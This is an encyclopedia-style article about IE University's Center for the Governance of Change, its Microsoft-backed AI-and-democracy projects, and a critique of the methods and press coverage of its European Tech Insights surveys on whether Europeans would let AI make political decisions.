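# IE University's Center for the Governance of Change and its surveys of European attitudes to AI

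## The center, its leadership and its work on AI policy

The Center for the Governance of Change (CGC) is an applied research center at IE University in Madrid. It studies how emerging technologies such as AI, quantum computing, neurotechnology and robotics affect society, and proposes policies in response. Its three research clusters are politics and policy, economic prosperity, and security. Its best-known product is European Tech Insights, an opinion survey it has run since 2019.

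Besides doing research, the center trains senior managers from companies, governments and international organizations. It also runs public conferences, technology competitions and conversation series, and produces documentaries. These activities overlap a good deal. A typical AI project consists of papers by outside experts, an event with a senior politician, and a set of recommendations for the kind of official who might attend one of the courses. The Governance of Change Club links students to the center's work. The center says that it does not follow the model of a traditional university research unit, which seems fair, since it operates more like a think tank based in a university.

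### Founding and leadership

Accounts of when the center began differ, but 2017 is the best answer. Manuel Muñiz, a scholar of international relations, became founding director that January, when he also became dean of IE's school of global affairs. The year matches his CV, *Manuel Muñiz*, on the website of Brookings, the Washington think tank where he is a nonresident fellow. It also fits the preface to the Center for the Governance of Change's *European Tech Insights 2019* (2019), according to which the center had launched seven research programs in the previous two years. The center analyzed that survey in February 2019, and two years earlier would be early 2017.

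IE University later dated the center's inception to 2018 in a notice about a new director, and a 2019 press release called the center "newly launched". Both are hard to reconcile with the seven programs already under way. The university probably publicized the center some time after it had started work.

Muñiz ran the center until 2020. He then joined the Spanish foreign ministry as State Secretary for Global Spain, a vice-minister's post that covered economic diplomacy, communications and a national strategy on technology. In 2021 he returned to IE as provost of the university and co-chair of the center. The other co-chair has been Diego del Alcázar Benjumea, who signed the 2019 preface with him.

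The first executive director was Diego Rubio, a professor of applied history. His biography at Santander, the Spanish bank, describes the center as newly created. Rubio wrote the first survey report with Carlos Lastra-Anadón, who was then research coordinator and later became director of research, according to IE University's *Carlos Xabel Lastra-Anadón*. Oscar Jonsson has been academic director, according to IE Insights, the university's magazine, which gives no dates.

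Irene Blázquez-Navarro, an international lawyer, became director after Muñiz's return. She had headed the strategic planning office in the National Security Department, part of the prime minister's office, from 2012 to 2020. She had also advised the Secretary of State for Global Spain, the post Muñiz held. *Democracy Reloaded* (2025), a report by Primavera De Filippi for the center, lists the senior staff as of that January: Muñiz as chair, Blázquez-Navarro as director, Carlos Luca de Tena as executive director, and Dario García de Viedma and Alex Roche as associate directors. Luca de Tena has worked in public-affairs consulting and co-wrote the survey.

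The center deals frequently with one government, often through a single office in the foreign ministry. This helps to explain why state secretaries attend its events. It also means that the center is fairly close to the people whose technology policy it comments on.

### The AI projects

Most of the center's AI work belongs to one series of projects, with Microsoft as a partner throughout. The first was Tech4Democracy, which is described in the center's *Launching AI4Democracy with Microsoft*, a report on the event that opened the next project. IE University ran Tech4Democracy with the US State Department, and with what the partners call strategic support from Microsoft, to study and promote technologies that strengthen democracy. The center organized startup competitions for the project in five countries, including Colombia and India, and worked with partners such as Stanford University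 and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

That event took place on November 15, 2023, at IE Tower in Madrid. Carme Artigas, at the time Spain's secretary of state for digitalization and AI, gave the keynote, and Katarina Wallin Bureau spoke for Microsoft. AI4Democracy had two tracks. One was a coalition with democratic governments and international organizations, which was to argue for policy action. The other, as the Center for the Governance of Change's *AI4Democracy* page sets out, was a series of four papers in 2024:

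- Deger Turan and Colleen McKenzie on AI as a source of information for policymakers
- Pedro Ramaciotti on moderating and depolarizing social media
- Nathan Sanders, Matthew Victor, Alicia Combaz and David Mas on public engagement with lawmaking
- Andrew Dwyer and Roxana Radu on protecting parliaments and elections from attack

De Filippi pulled these together in the final report. One of the main examples is Talk to the City, a tool that groups similar views from survey answers or interviews and shows where a population agrees and disagrees. De Filippi also describes how such a system can fail. In 2017 bots sent the US Federal Communications Commission more than a million fake comments on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Regulators caught the fraud because the comments were so repetitive, but a modern language model can write a million varied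 ones. De Filippi recommends using software that looks for odd timing or clustering, and offering phone and in-person consultation alongside web forms. The report also recommends that governments explain how they will weigh public input and then show what resulted from it.

A main conclusion in the center's announcement, *New Report*, is that political systems need a "fundamental reimagining". That is much more ambitious than most of the examples, which are tools for sorting comments and summarizing bills.

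AI 4 Democratic Prosperity, the third phase, began in the fall of 2025 and adds economics. Its premise is that shared prosperity and stable democracy can reinforce each other, and that AI affects both. According to the project's page, the center plans four papers, a small real-world pilot and a final report. The pilot is meant to test how closely conditions of shared prosperity are associated with the strength and stability of democracies. A small pilot seems unlikely to measure that, because stability is a property of whole countries over years.

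Two events have accompanied the papers. Teresa Ribera, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, gave the keynote at the launch in fall 2025, under the title "Future Europe: A Vision for Prosperity and Democracy". María González Veracruz, who held the state secretary post that Artigas had held in 2023, gave the keynote at "Fostering Prosperous Democracies in the Age of AI" the following winter.

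The papers do not take a common position. Zach Meyers's *European Economic Growth in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that Europe should adopt AI wherever it comes from, even if this temporarily increases its dependence on foreign suppliers. Meyers, research director at the Centre on Regulation in Europe, bases his case on productivity. European companies have tended to adopt new technology 10 to 15 years after American ones, and he argues that missing a second boom would be costly. In his view, competing directly with the largest general-purpose AI models would mean entering a market where scale and an early start determine success, and "buy European" rules would slow adoption. He recommends that Europe instead build on industrial uses of AI and on products that others need from it, such as the chip-printing machines made by the Dutch firm ASML.

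The Center for the Governance of Change's summary, *Europe Can Advance Productivity and Economic Growth*, condenses the recommendations into three areas. Governments should change pension laws so that more money reaches AI investment. They should make it easier for firms to take risks, while protecting the workers who lose out. They should also simplify AI regulation and explain it better, without repealing it.

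Rachel Lipson wrote the paper on entry-level jobs. The newest paper, *AI and Democratic Citizenship*, came out in September 2026. It is by Benedetta Giovanola, who is much more worried about power than Meyers is. The paper examines how AI affects four capacities of citizens: to form their own beliefs, deal with one another as equals, influence collective decisions, and dissent and seek justice. One of its cases is a fake audio clip of a Slovak party leader discussing electoral fraud, which spread two days before the 2023 parliamentary vote, during the legal campaign silence, when a rebuttal was nearly impossible. Giovanola argues that AI's effects depend on who designs, deploys and governs it, and recommends protecting reliable information, rebuilding civic life, expanding citizen deliberation and putting AI under more democratic control.

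The Center for the Governance of Change lists two further projects on its website menu. AI4Gov-X is a joint platform where European governments learn about AI, experiment with it and share what they know. Going by its name, AI Policy Pathways for the Arab Region advises Arab governments on AI policy. The UN's commission for Western Asia is one of the center's partners and would be the natural partner for this project, but the partner list does not show which projects each partner works on.

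### One report in detail: AI in policymaking

*Better Policymaking in the Age of AI* (2025), by Rony Medaglia, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, is the paper closest to the survey's best-known question, whether AI should take part in government. It divides the work of government into four stages (setting the agenda, formulating a policy, carrying it out and evaluating it) and examines how AI could help or harm each one, rather than whether AI should replace politicians.

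AI may help governments listen to the public better when they set their agendas. Medaglia cites experiments with more than 5,000 participants in which an AI mediator, the "Habermas Machine", wrote better statements of a group's shared opinion than human mediators did, while still including minority criticism. In Madrid, language-processing software grouped and summarized proposals residents had sent to the city council. Such systems may represent people who are already comfortable online better than they represent others. A government could also use the same software to watch for dissent.

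AI can help officials formulate policy by simulating its effects, searching existing law and flagging ambiguities in a draft. It can also produce false information. A model that the European Parliament used to answer questions about its historical archives misidentified the first President of the European Commission. Medaglia also cites the French family benefits agency, which scored claimants for the risk of fraud or overpayment. Civil-society groups say the scoring discriminates against disabled people and single mothers.

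AI brings the most immediate gains when governments carry out policy, through faster processing of claims, plainer official texts and services that fit the person. In a Finnish pilot, AI helped young people who care for relatives find support they had not known to ask for. But online services still require internet access and a digital identity, and when an automated decision does harm, it may be unclear whether the agency or its contractor is accountable. Medaglia's main concern at the evaluation stage is automation bias, the habit of trusting a computer's output over other evidence. The British algorithm that replaced cancelled school-leaving exams disproportionately marked down disadvantaged students, and officials kept relying on its supposed objectivity.

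Some risks apply to all four stages. Civil servants may lose skills, data centers use a lot of power and water, and governments may find it hard to leave a supplier once their work depends on its systems (vendor lock-in). Medaglia also asserts that AI systems cannot go beyond their training and so cannot find new approaches to old problems. The paper gives no evidence for this claim, and AI's record in research has since made it outdated.

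Medaglia therefore makes three recommendations. First, governments should train officials in AI; in a survey Medaglia cites of nearly 5,000 European employees, only 18% of public-sector workers felt sufficiently trained. Second, governments should check systems for discrimination and legality before using them, involve lawyers, ethicists and outside observers in purchasing, and state in contracts who is liable. Third, they should invest in open, European infrastructure, with open licenses for publicly funded models and public money for computing power and large-scale training. Medaglia thinks audits, rights assessments and broader purchasing teams will not be enough by themselves and calls public investment "a decisive factor".

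The paper's position here conflicts with that of Meyers, who doubts that Europe can afford such a race. Medaglia does not estimate the plan's cost and so leaves Meyers's objection unanswered. The training proposals are easier to accept, though one of them would expand AI4Gov-X, which the publisher lists among its own projects, into a Europe-wide academy.

The paper concludes that formulation and implementation are the most dangerous stages for using AI, while agenda-setting and evaluation leave more room to experiment. Its examples support only part of that ranking. The French case appears under formulation, although scoring benefit claimants is implementation by the paper's own definition. An Estonian tool appears under evaluation, although it assesses unemployed people, not policies. If both were moved to implementation, that stage would look even riskier, and the case against AI in formulation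 would rest mainly on invented facts and opaque reasoning. Those are real problems, but a careful official has a chance to catch them in a draft, while a claimant may never learn of a bad risk score.

### Partners, money and independence

The center's partner list includes the logos of the European Commission, the European Research Council, the UN Development Programme, the UN-linked Joint SDG Fund, the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds, Meta and Amazon. It omits Microsoft, which took part in all three democracy projects, so it is not a full list of backers. The list does not show who paid for what, and neither it nor the project pages give any sums.

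Two Microsoft employees, Nikki Freeman and Jordan Usdan, sat on the advisory board of AI4Democracy. The page for the current project carries a notice that the project's publications do not necessarily reflect Microsoft's views. The notice does not cover whether the company sees drafts or has a say in the topics.

The publications themselves are some evidence that the center is not a mouthpiece for its sponsor. Medaglia wants less dependence on dominant suppliers, and Giovanola objects to power in the hands of a few unaccountable companies. Roche and Ruiz, who work at the center, go further in *AI of the People, by the People, and for the People*. They complain that a handful of profit-seeking firms own the most powerful models, and call for publicly funded, open alternatives. Meyers's advice to adopt foreign AI now would suit Microsoft, but Meyers gives economic reasons that can be judged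 independently of the sponsorship.

Some weaker evidence suggests that sponsorship may have influenced the work. Medaglia names no company when discussing lock-in and adds that these dynamics "do not imply inherent problems", though that may be ordinary academic caution. If sponsorship had any effect, it was more likely on the choice of question. All three projects set out to find how technology can help democracy, and a company that sells AI has good reason to like that starting point.

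### European Tech Insights

The center began the survey to add the public's views to those of the academics and officials it already consulted. The 2019 report names no outside sponsor, and its preface promised more editions. Muñiz and Alcázar wrote there that they had founded the center in the belief that society was badly prepared for new technology, and they read the first results as a demand for more policy "on virtually every front". The center has some stake in that reading, because it trains officials and recommends policy on this subject.

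## How the European Tech Insights survey is carried out

The center published European Tech Insights every year from 2019 to 2025. No 2026 edition seems to be out yet. On December 4, 2026, the survey's web page, IE University's *European Tech Insights* (2025), still listed the 2025 edition as the latest. The 2026 edition may still be coming, since the center did not announce the 2025 results until December 14 of that year.

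| Edition | Fieldwork | Countries | Respondents | Panel supplier | Main themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | January 2019 | 8 | 2,576 | SurveyMonkey | Worries about technology, automation |
| 2020 | January and April 2020 | 11 (3 outside Europe) | 2,883 | Netquest | Privacy, the pandemic, Big Tech |
| 2021 | January 2021 (Part I) | 11 (2 outside Europe) | 2,769 | Netquest | The pandemic, democracy, AI |
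| 2022 | – (published October 2022) | at least 10 | – | – | War in Ukraine, democracy |
| 2023 | August 2023 | 10 | 3,003 | Netquest | Generative AI, data, biotechnology |
| 2024 | – (published October 2024) | 10 | 3,006, plus 47 public servants | Netquest; Apolitical for the public servants | AI in elections and public services |
| 2025 | October 2025 | 10 | 3,010 | Netquest | Geopolitics, defense, AI in daily life |

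The web page describes the 2022 edition only by its themes, so the country count for that year comes from the 2023 report, which has 2022 figures for ten countries. The early reports are slightly inconsistent about which countries they cover. In 2019 the Center for the Governance of Change listed seven countries in the text but also had results for an eighth, Portugal. The method page of IE University's *European Tech Insights 2020* (2020) names Ireland and Portugal, but the charts have Estonia and Poland instead.

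The design has been steadier since 2023, with the same supplier and about 300 people in each of the same ten countries. The center also publishes the wording of its questions and breaks most results down by country. This is good practice, and most of the checks below depend on it.

### Who answers

The survey uses opt-in online panels, made up of people who have signed up to answer surveys for small rewards. In 2019 the panel belonged to SurveyMonkey, an American survey company, which randomly assigned members to this survey or another task. Netquest, a market-research company, and its affiliates recruit panel members through social media, direct mail and referrals from other members, according to IE University's *European Tech Insights 2023* (2023).

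In a random sample, researchers draw people from a nearly complete list of the population, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. SurveyMonkey's random assignment does not achieve this because it includes only people who have already joined.

The center balances each national sample to resemble the country's population. In 2020 and 2021 it balanced them only by age and sex, according to IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021 (Part I)* (2021). By 2023 it had added region and education. The center does not explain whether it uses quotas (for example, turning away young men once enough have responded) or weights (counting each young man's answers less if too many have responded).

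In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), 46.2% of people with basic education think technological change is too fast, compared with 25.5% of those with advanced education. A panel with too many graduates would therefore understate Europeans' concern about the pace of change, and balancing the panel by education largely corrects this.

But balancing cannot correct for differences between people of the same age, gender, region and education. A 70-year-old who fills in online questionnaires for rewards is probably more comfortable with technology than a neighbor of the same age and schooling who never goes online. Suppose 10% of adults never go online, and 70% of them think change is too fast, compared with 33% of everyone else. The true figure for the population would be 36.7%, but a survey of an online panel would give about 33%, however many members took part.

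### The margin of error

The margin of error is how far chance in drawing a random sample would usually move a percentage. At 95% confidence the formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people who chose an answer and n is the number of people asked. Pollsters usually quote the margin for p = 50%, where it is widest. That margin is 1.8 points for the 3,010 people surveyed in 2025 and 5.7 points for 300 people in one country. A gap between two such countries has to be about 8 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

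The formula strictly applies only to random samples. For an opt-in panel, its result is best treated as an optimistic estimate because it leaves out any error from who joins the panel.

The 2019 report gives a margin of error of 3% for 300 people per country, but the formula requires about 1,070 people for a margin that small. The calculation may have left out the factor of 1.96, because without it the result for 300 people is 2.9 points.

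For the 2020 edition, the center repeated some of its January questions in April, after the pandemic began, in Spain, Italy, the United States and China. IE University reports that willingness to give up some privacy for safety or economic growth rose by 15 points in Italy and 4 in Spain. If each round had 250 different people per country, chance alone could easily produce a change of up to 9 points. That could explain the rise in Spain, but the rise in Italy is too large.

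The smallest sample, 47 public servants, is in IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024). The center reached them through Apolitical, an online network for government workers. They came from the same ten countries as the citizens surveyed, an average of fewer than five per country. The margin of error is 14 points, which doesn't account for any bias from surveying only officials who join such a network and answer its surveys.

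IE University describes its sample of 47 public servants as small, but reports their results to a tenth of a percentage point next to the public's. One chart gives two answers 2.0% each, which is impossible with 47 people because one person would be 2.1%. Very large gaps between the two groups may still mean something. For example, 73.9% of the public servants thought AI would be used mostly badly in elections, compared with 40.1% of citizens. Smaller gaps, such as the 8 points on whether hackers could change an election result, are not worth interpreting.

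### What "Europeans" means

The headline figures come from the European aggregate, which gives each country roughly the same weight. The 2025 question on whether Europe should side with the United States or China makes this easy to check. IE University reports these shares for the United States:

| Country | Side with the US |
|---|---|
| Poland | 79.8% |
| United Kingdom | 78.9% |
| Romania | 77.7% |
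| Sweden | 75.5% |
| Netherlands | 73.1% |
| Estonia | 72.3% |
| Germany | 72.0% |
| France | 68.7% |
| Italy | 65.0% |
| Spain | 47.2% |

The reported European figure of 71.0% matches the plain average of the ten countries' figures, which is 71.02%. Estonia therefore counts as much as Germany, which has about 60 times as many people. Weighting the countries by their rounded populations gives about 70%.

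The difference is small here because the big countries are on both sides of the average. It is larger for the 2024 question about AI in elections, where the British, Spanish and Germans were the most likely to expect bad uses, and the Estonians and Romanians the least likely. Weighting by population raises the European figure for that question from 40.1% to about 44%, a bigger change than the margin of error.

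The survey's figure for "Europeans" is a simple average of ten countries, one of them outside the EU. Equal samples are sensible for comparing countries because they give Estonia a usable result of its own. Weighting by population would also widen the aggregate's margin of error slightly, from 1.8 to about 2.1 points, because the answers of 300 Germans would then make up a fifth of the result, but the center could still publish a weighted figure alongside the simple one.

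### Forced choices and missing answers

Many of the questions are forced choices between opposed answers, with no middle option, so the treatment of people who have no opinion matters a great deal.

IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021 (Part II)* (2021) included "I don't know" as a possible answer to the US-or-China question, and 47% of Europeans chose the United States, 12% chose China and 41% did not know. In 2023 and 2024 the center treated "don't know" and blank answers as missing data and calculated its percentages from the remaining answers. Calculated the same way, the 2021 share for the United States would be 80% instead of 47%. The charts for 2023 and 2024 do not show how many answers the center removed.

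Removing answers can also affect the balance between countries, because a country where many people are undecided then counts for less. This may be why the 2023 aggregate for siding with the United States is 86%, although the country figures average 85.1%. The gap is larger on a 2024 question about whether people knew their government used AI, where IE University reports 39.1% for Europe but the country figures average 43.4%. Missing answers might explain that too, or the chart may contain a mistake.

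The 2025 report has no note on missing answers, and it looks as if there were none. On question after question, Italy's percentages correspond to whole numbers of people out of 300 (192, 195, 219 and 185, for instance). Respondents probably had to pick one of the listed answers.

This affects the result that the center publicized most that year. The share siding with China rose from 14% in 2023 to 29% in 2025, and IE University announced that support for "closer ties to China" had grown. But undecided people forced to choose may answer more or less at random, which would pull any result toward 50%. If the undecided people in 2021 had split evenly, the result would have been 67.5% to 32.5%, instead of 80% to 20% with them left out. Part of the 15-point rise could therefore come from a change in how the center handled people without an opinion.

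Random answers from undecided people are unlikely to explain the whole change. In Spain, support for the United States fell from 80% to 47.2%, and random answers could cause so large a drop only if nearly everyone were undecided. Support also fell in all ten countries, though Italy's drop of 3 points is well within the margin of error.

Even so, "closer ties" is a poor description of the result. The question is about which side to take in a confrontation, and it has no option for people who want Europe to stay out. Some may have chosen China mainly to reject Washington. The next question in the 2025 survey, on how to respond to threats from the Trump administration and Big Tech executives, had a middle option, which 58.6% chose. Other answers in the same survey also do not suggest that the public is eager for a closer relationship with China. Europe-wide limits on exporting sensitive technology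 to rival countries had the support of 69.6%, and 39.9% were willing to pay more for technology products to reduce reliance on China.

The 2025 defense question has a different problem. Its introduction mentions that recent surveys show broad support for increasing defense spending. People then had to say whether they would support defense spending "if it meant reducing budgets for welfare and social spending". Among respondents, 47.2% said yes and 52.8% said no.

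In the report's highlights, IE University writes that "a large share" of Europeans, 47%, would accept higher defense spending even with cuts to social programs, while on the web page it emphasizes that a majority, 53%, would not. Both versions follow the same opening sentence, which says that support for defense has become part of public sentiment. The text beside the chart is worse, because it describes the 52.8% as opposing an increase in defense spending. The question only measures support for funding defense through cuts to social programs, so someone who would fund it through higher taxes or borrowing, but not through those cuts, would also have answered no.

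Publishing the "don't know" answers does not guarantee careful reporting either. In 2021 IE University called 42% support for facial recognition a majority, when 41% were opposed and 17% did not know. The 2019 report seems to mix the two methods. Support for banning political content from social networks was 53% among Europeans overall, but between 57% and 62% in every age group. An overall average cannot be lower than the figure for every group, so the overall figure presumably counts people who gave no answer, and the age figures leave them out.

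### Comparing one year with another

The center writes mostly new questions each year, which keeps the survey topical but leaves few results that can be compared over time. In its 2023 and 2024 reports, the center identified only one question that it repeats annually, on limiting automation by law, and the 2025 edition does not include it. Other questions return occasionally, such as the one on the United States and China. The mix of countries has also changed. The 2019 survey covered no countries in central or eastern Europe, unless Germany is counted, while Estonia, Poland and Romania are now three of the ten countries surveyed.

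Little evidence therefore supports some of the center's claims about trends. In the 2025 highlights, IE University describes opposition to AI teachers' aids, AI money managers and AI bosses as signs of "growing distrust of automation". The report has no earlier figures for these questions, so it can't show whether distrust is growing.

The summaries also contain mistakes. In the 2024 highlights, IE University reports that citizens rated their governments' use of technology 3.23 out of 5. The chart shows 2.8, which matches the average of the country scores. Public servants gave 3.2, so someone probably copied the wrong group's score. The error puts the citizens' rating above 3, which means "fair" on this scale, when it was slightly below. In the first 2021 report, IE University gives the share of Europeans who think social networks have increased political division as 59% in the introduction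 and 56% in the chart. The country figures average 56%, so the chart is right here too.

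## Whether Europeans would let AI make political and public decisions

The center has asked about AI in government in three main ways. In 2019, 25% of respondents supported letting AI make decisions for a whole country. In 2021, 51% supported giving AI seats in parliament. In 2024, support for using AI to run particular services, such as processing tax returns, ranged from 36% to 79% depending on the service. Most of this variation seems to come from what the center asked and which answers it offered. The results do not fit very well with headlines, which often merge them into one story about Europeans wanting machines to replace their politicians.

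### Running the country

In its 2019 survey, the Center for the Governance of Change asked people how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country". It reported that 25% were somewhat or totally in favor, with support ranging from 19% in Portugal to 43% in the Netherlands.

The 25% looks too low, because the eight country figures average 29% and only Portugal's is below 25%. The center did not explain the gap, and weighting the countries by population also gives about 29%. The most likely cause is missing answers, as with the 2019 question on banning political content. On a question about robots in the same survey, 14% of people gave no response. If about as many skipped this one, 29% of those who answered would be 25% of the whole sample.

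The center also concluded that gender and education made no difference. But in its own charts, men were more favorable than women, and graduates more favorable than non-graduates, by 7 to 9 points, which is more than chance would usually produce in a sample of this size.

The result's meaning began to change in IE University's press release, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019). The survey question did not ask people to choose between AI and politicians, and people can favor letting AI make some important decisions while still wanting politicians to make the rest. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) repeated the stronger version, that a quarter of people would prefer AI to politicians. Quartz did warn its readers that algorithms can carry their programmers' prejudices.

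Rubio, the center's executive director at the time, attributed the result to growing mistrust of governments and politicians. The Netherlands doesn't fit that explanation well, since the Dutch were by far the most favorable but usually trust their institutions more than the Spanish or the Italians do.

### Seats in parliament

The center's most famous survey result is in *European Tech Insights 2021*, which asked for people's views on cutting the number of members in their national parliament and filling the freed seats with an AI algorithm that "would have access to your data to maximise your interests". Respondents could be strongly or somewhat in favor, or strongly or somewhat against. There was no middle option and no "I don't know", although several other questions in the survey had one. In total, 51% were in favor, 16% strongly and 35% somewhat.

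This question combines two proposals, shrinking parliament and putting an AI in it, but allows only one answer. Someone who mainly wants fewer politicians has a reason to say yes, whatever they think of AI. The number of seats that would go to AI is also unspecified, so some respondents may have pictured a few algorithms among hundreds of members, and others a parliament run by software.

The promise to "maximise your interests" is also a problem, because parliaments decide between people whose interests conflict and no algorithm could keep that promise to everyone. Respondents were in effect judging a representative who works for them personally, and the only downside in the question was having to give access to their data.

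The results by country make it doubtful that the center's questions measure one underlying attitude. The last column shows the results of a 2024 question about an app that votes on a person's behalf.

| Country | 2019: AI makes important decisions | 2021: seats for an algorithm | 2021: strongly in favor | 2024: an app votes for you |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 26% | 66% | 34% | 10.5% |
| Italy | 28% | 59% | 29% | 16.4% |
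| Estonia | – | 56% | 10% | 22.0% |
| Poland | – | 55% | 20% | 33.1% |
| France | 25% | 52% | 18% | 13.4% |
| Sweden | – | 47% | 10% | 26.1% |
| Germany | 31% | 46% | 15% | 21.0% |
| Netherlands | 43% | 44% | 6% | 30.2% |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 31% | 4% | 7.0% |
| Ireland | 29% | – | – | – |
| Portugal | 19% | – | – | – |
| Romania | – | – | – | 31.4% |
| Published European figure | 25% | 51% | 16% | 21.2% |

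Of the six countries surveyed in both 2019 and 2021, the three most favorable in 2019 (the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom) were the three least favorable in 2021. Support in Spain rose from 26% to 66% over those two years, but in 2024 only 10.5% of Spaniards would trust an app with their vote. It's hard to see how opinions about AI could change that much. Opinions about parliaments are a more natural explanation, at least for 2021. In September 2020, four months before the fieldwork, about 70% of Italian voters had approved cutting the size of their parliament by more than a third.

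Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents were in favor and 60% of Americans were against.

Another question in the same survey gives more reason for doubt. Only 30% of respondents chose AI over a human to decide on their welfare payments, even though the center had told them that AI is often more accurate than humans. At least a fifth of respondents therefore favored algorithms in parliament but wanted a human to make this decision.

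Support for the idea was 60% among people aged 25 to 34 and 56% among those aged 35 to 44, but only 47% among 18- to 24-year-olds, the same as among people over 64. IE University's statement that younger generations particularly support the idea is therefore not true of the youngest group.

IE University's key findings already shortened the proposal to replacing parliamentarians with algorithms, and its press release, *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, changed the algorithms to robots. A CNBC story republished by NBC Washington was more careful. It described the cut in the number of parliamentarians and said that people wanted to replace "some" of them, but it left out the promise to maximize people's interests. The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI* (2021) strayed furthest from the proposal, and also counted the Chinese and American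 respondents as Europeans.

The Jakarta Post (2026) quoted the figure five years later as evidence of strong acceptance of automated political decisions. Ted Lechterman, who holds a chair in AI ethics at IE University, correctly describes the poll as being about replacing "at least some" politicians, but takes it as a sign of broad support for AI in politics.

The Next Web mainly argued that the 51% are wrong, because an AI parliamentarian would inherit the biases in its training data and nobody could hold it to account for a bad decision as they can a human politician. It added that governments could tune the system until it produced the decisions they wanted, a kind of automated gerrymandering. This last objection seems the strongest. Even if the system were unbiased and explained itself well, whoever set its goal would control its vote in parliament. As for what Europeans believe, The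 Next Web remarked that the survey seemed to reveal more about people's feelings toward politicians than toward AI.

### Distrust of politicians or trust in AI

The center's researchers said much the same. Jonsson, its academic director, told CNBC that belief in democracy had been declining for decades, that people blame politicians, and that few voters know who their representative is or what that person does. This explanation is plausible, but the center published the answers only by country, age group and overall, so readers cannot tell from its report whether the people in favor were the ones who distrusted politicians. Academic researchers have tested the idea more directly, with mixed results.

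Spatola and Macdorman (2021), in *Why Real Citizens Would Turn to Artificial Leaders*, support Jonsson's reading. In two experiments and a follow-up study, they found that people are more willing to accept AI decision-makers in politics and security when they consider their leaders untrustworthy, disappointing or immoral. Corruption may also matter. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* cites evidence that support for AI in decision-making is higher in more corrupt countries. In the center's 2021 survey, Europeans ranked ending corruption as the most important step toward restoring their belief in democracy.

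The best contrary evidence comes from König's *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* (2023), which asked 1,115 members of a German online panel to rate six uses of AI on a five-point scale. Support fell as the AI's authority rose. Only routine administrative tasks scored above the midpoint, and support was very low for AI making decisions in place of politicians or standing for election. In the center's 2021 survey, 46% of Germans favored giving seats to an algorithm, but König criticizes the question for asking about AI and a smaller parliament at the same time.

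König then estimated how closely each attitude was associated with support for AI, holding the others constant. Political discontent mattered little. People satisfied with democracy were slightly less willing to let AI replace politicians, but alienation from politics had no clear effect. Populists and people who valued pluralism and open disagreement were less supportive, while people who thought politics should simply give citizens what they want were more supportive. The center's question described something close to that view of politics, so its wording probably appealed to the people most open to the idea.

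König's criticism does not fully explain the difference in results, because 31% of Germans were in favor in 2019, when the question did not mention parliamentary seats. König's scale had a midpoint for undecided people, which probably explains part of the difference.

In Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, the split between helping and replacing politicians is even clearer.

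A November 2024 survey covered 990 people in the United Kingdom and 2,117 in Japan. Nearly four in five British respondents completely rejected the idea of AI or robots making decisions in place of politicians, and almost half rejected even AI that helps parliamentarians make better decisions. Japanese respondents were less hostile, but most also disliked the idea of replacing politicians.

Pickering and colleagues found that in Japan, people who trusted the government more were more supportive of both AI that assists parliamentarians and AI that replaces them. In the United Kingdom, trust in government went with more support for AI that assists parliamentarians but had no clear link with support for replacing them. If discontent drove support for AI, we would expect more support among people who distrust the government. Trust may matter because a government would presumably buy and run the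 AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a survey experiment on tax, welfare and bail, average trust in government was only about 3 on a seven-point scale, yet 49.0% wanted the government to use less AI and 19.3% wanted more.

People who distrust politicians also do not necessarily want AI to govern. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports on a series of online discussions in which 58% of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials. Only 38% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives.

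People may be more open to giving AI a limited share of power. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of the sample would approve of a system that gives AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. The chapter also lists AI candidates and parties from New Zealand, Denmark, Japan and elsewhere, which attracted more attention from the media than from voters.

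Discontent probably explains some of the 51%, but less than Jonsson suggested, and the question's wording explains a good deal. Spain would be the best place to check. In *Supporting the technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Moreno-Bella, Dono and Moya (2025) published answers from 1,541 Spaniards on the panel of Netquest, the center's supplier. One statement in their survey was that parliament would work better if AI made the important decisions. It did not mention cutting seats or serving the respondent's interests. Their data also cover financial worries and political orientation.

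### AI in elections

The center's 2024 survey asked people to imagine an app that suggests candidates based on their political opinions, then asked whether they would trust it to vote for them. Overall, 21.2% said yes. Support fell steadily with age, from 34.8% of those aged 18 to 24 to 8.8% of those aged 65 and over. The publicity focused on the young, and Apolitical's *Report shows wide generational "AI divide"* (2024) put the "one in three" in its title, although almost two-thirds of the youngest group would not trust the app.

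People were also wary of giving AI much smaller tasks. Only 34.9% would trust AI tools to summarize parliamentary debates accurately, and 20.7% trusted AI more than traditional surveys to predict election results.

Another widely reported finding was that 31% of Europeans said AI had influenced their vote. Respondents were asked whether targeted advertising, AI-generated fake news or the algorithms that make content go viral had ever done so, and someone who once changed their mind after seeing a viral post could reasonably say yes. The share who said yes ranged from 13.8% in the United Kingdom to 52.0% in Poland. These figures are self-reported, and people may misjudge what influenced their vote.

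IE University's *67% of Europeans fear AI manipulation in elections* (2024) misdescribes the survey result in its title. The center told people that hackers were getting better at breaking into computers and asked "how likely is it that hackers could change the results of an election", and 67% answered "somewhat likely" or "very likely". The question did not mention AI or ask whether people were afraid.

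In a separate question, the center asked about AI in elections. Of the respondents, 40.1% expected people to use it mostly in a bad way, such as for disinformation or manipulating voters, so an accurate headline would have given a figure of about 40%. The other 59.9% expected mostly good uses or thought AI plays no role.

The press release contains the correct description as well, since its subheading attributes the 67% to hackers. Apolitical printed both versions one after the other. Most of the coverage took the wrong one:

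- TRT World's *67 percent of Europeans fear AI manipulation in elections, survey reveals* (2024) repeated it in the title.
- Davies (2024), in *Europeans don't trust AI when it comes to elections*, wrote for Euronews that the "vast majority" feared AI manipulation.
- Quinn, in *UK Leads Europe in AI Election Interference Fears*, combined the two questions, with 67% of Europeans worried about hacking by AI and the United Kingdom on top at 54%.

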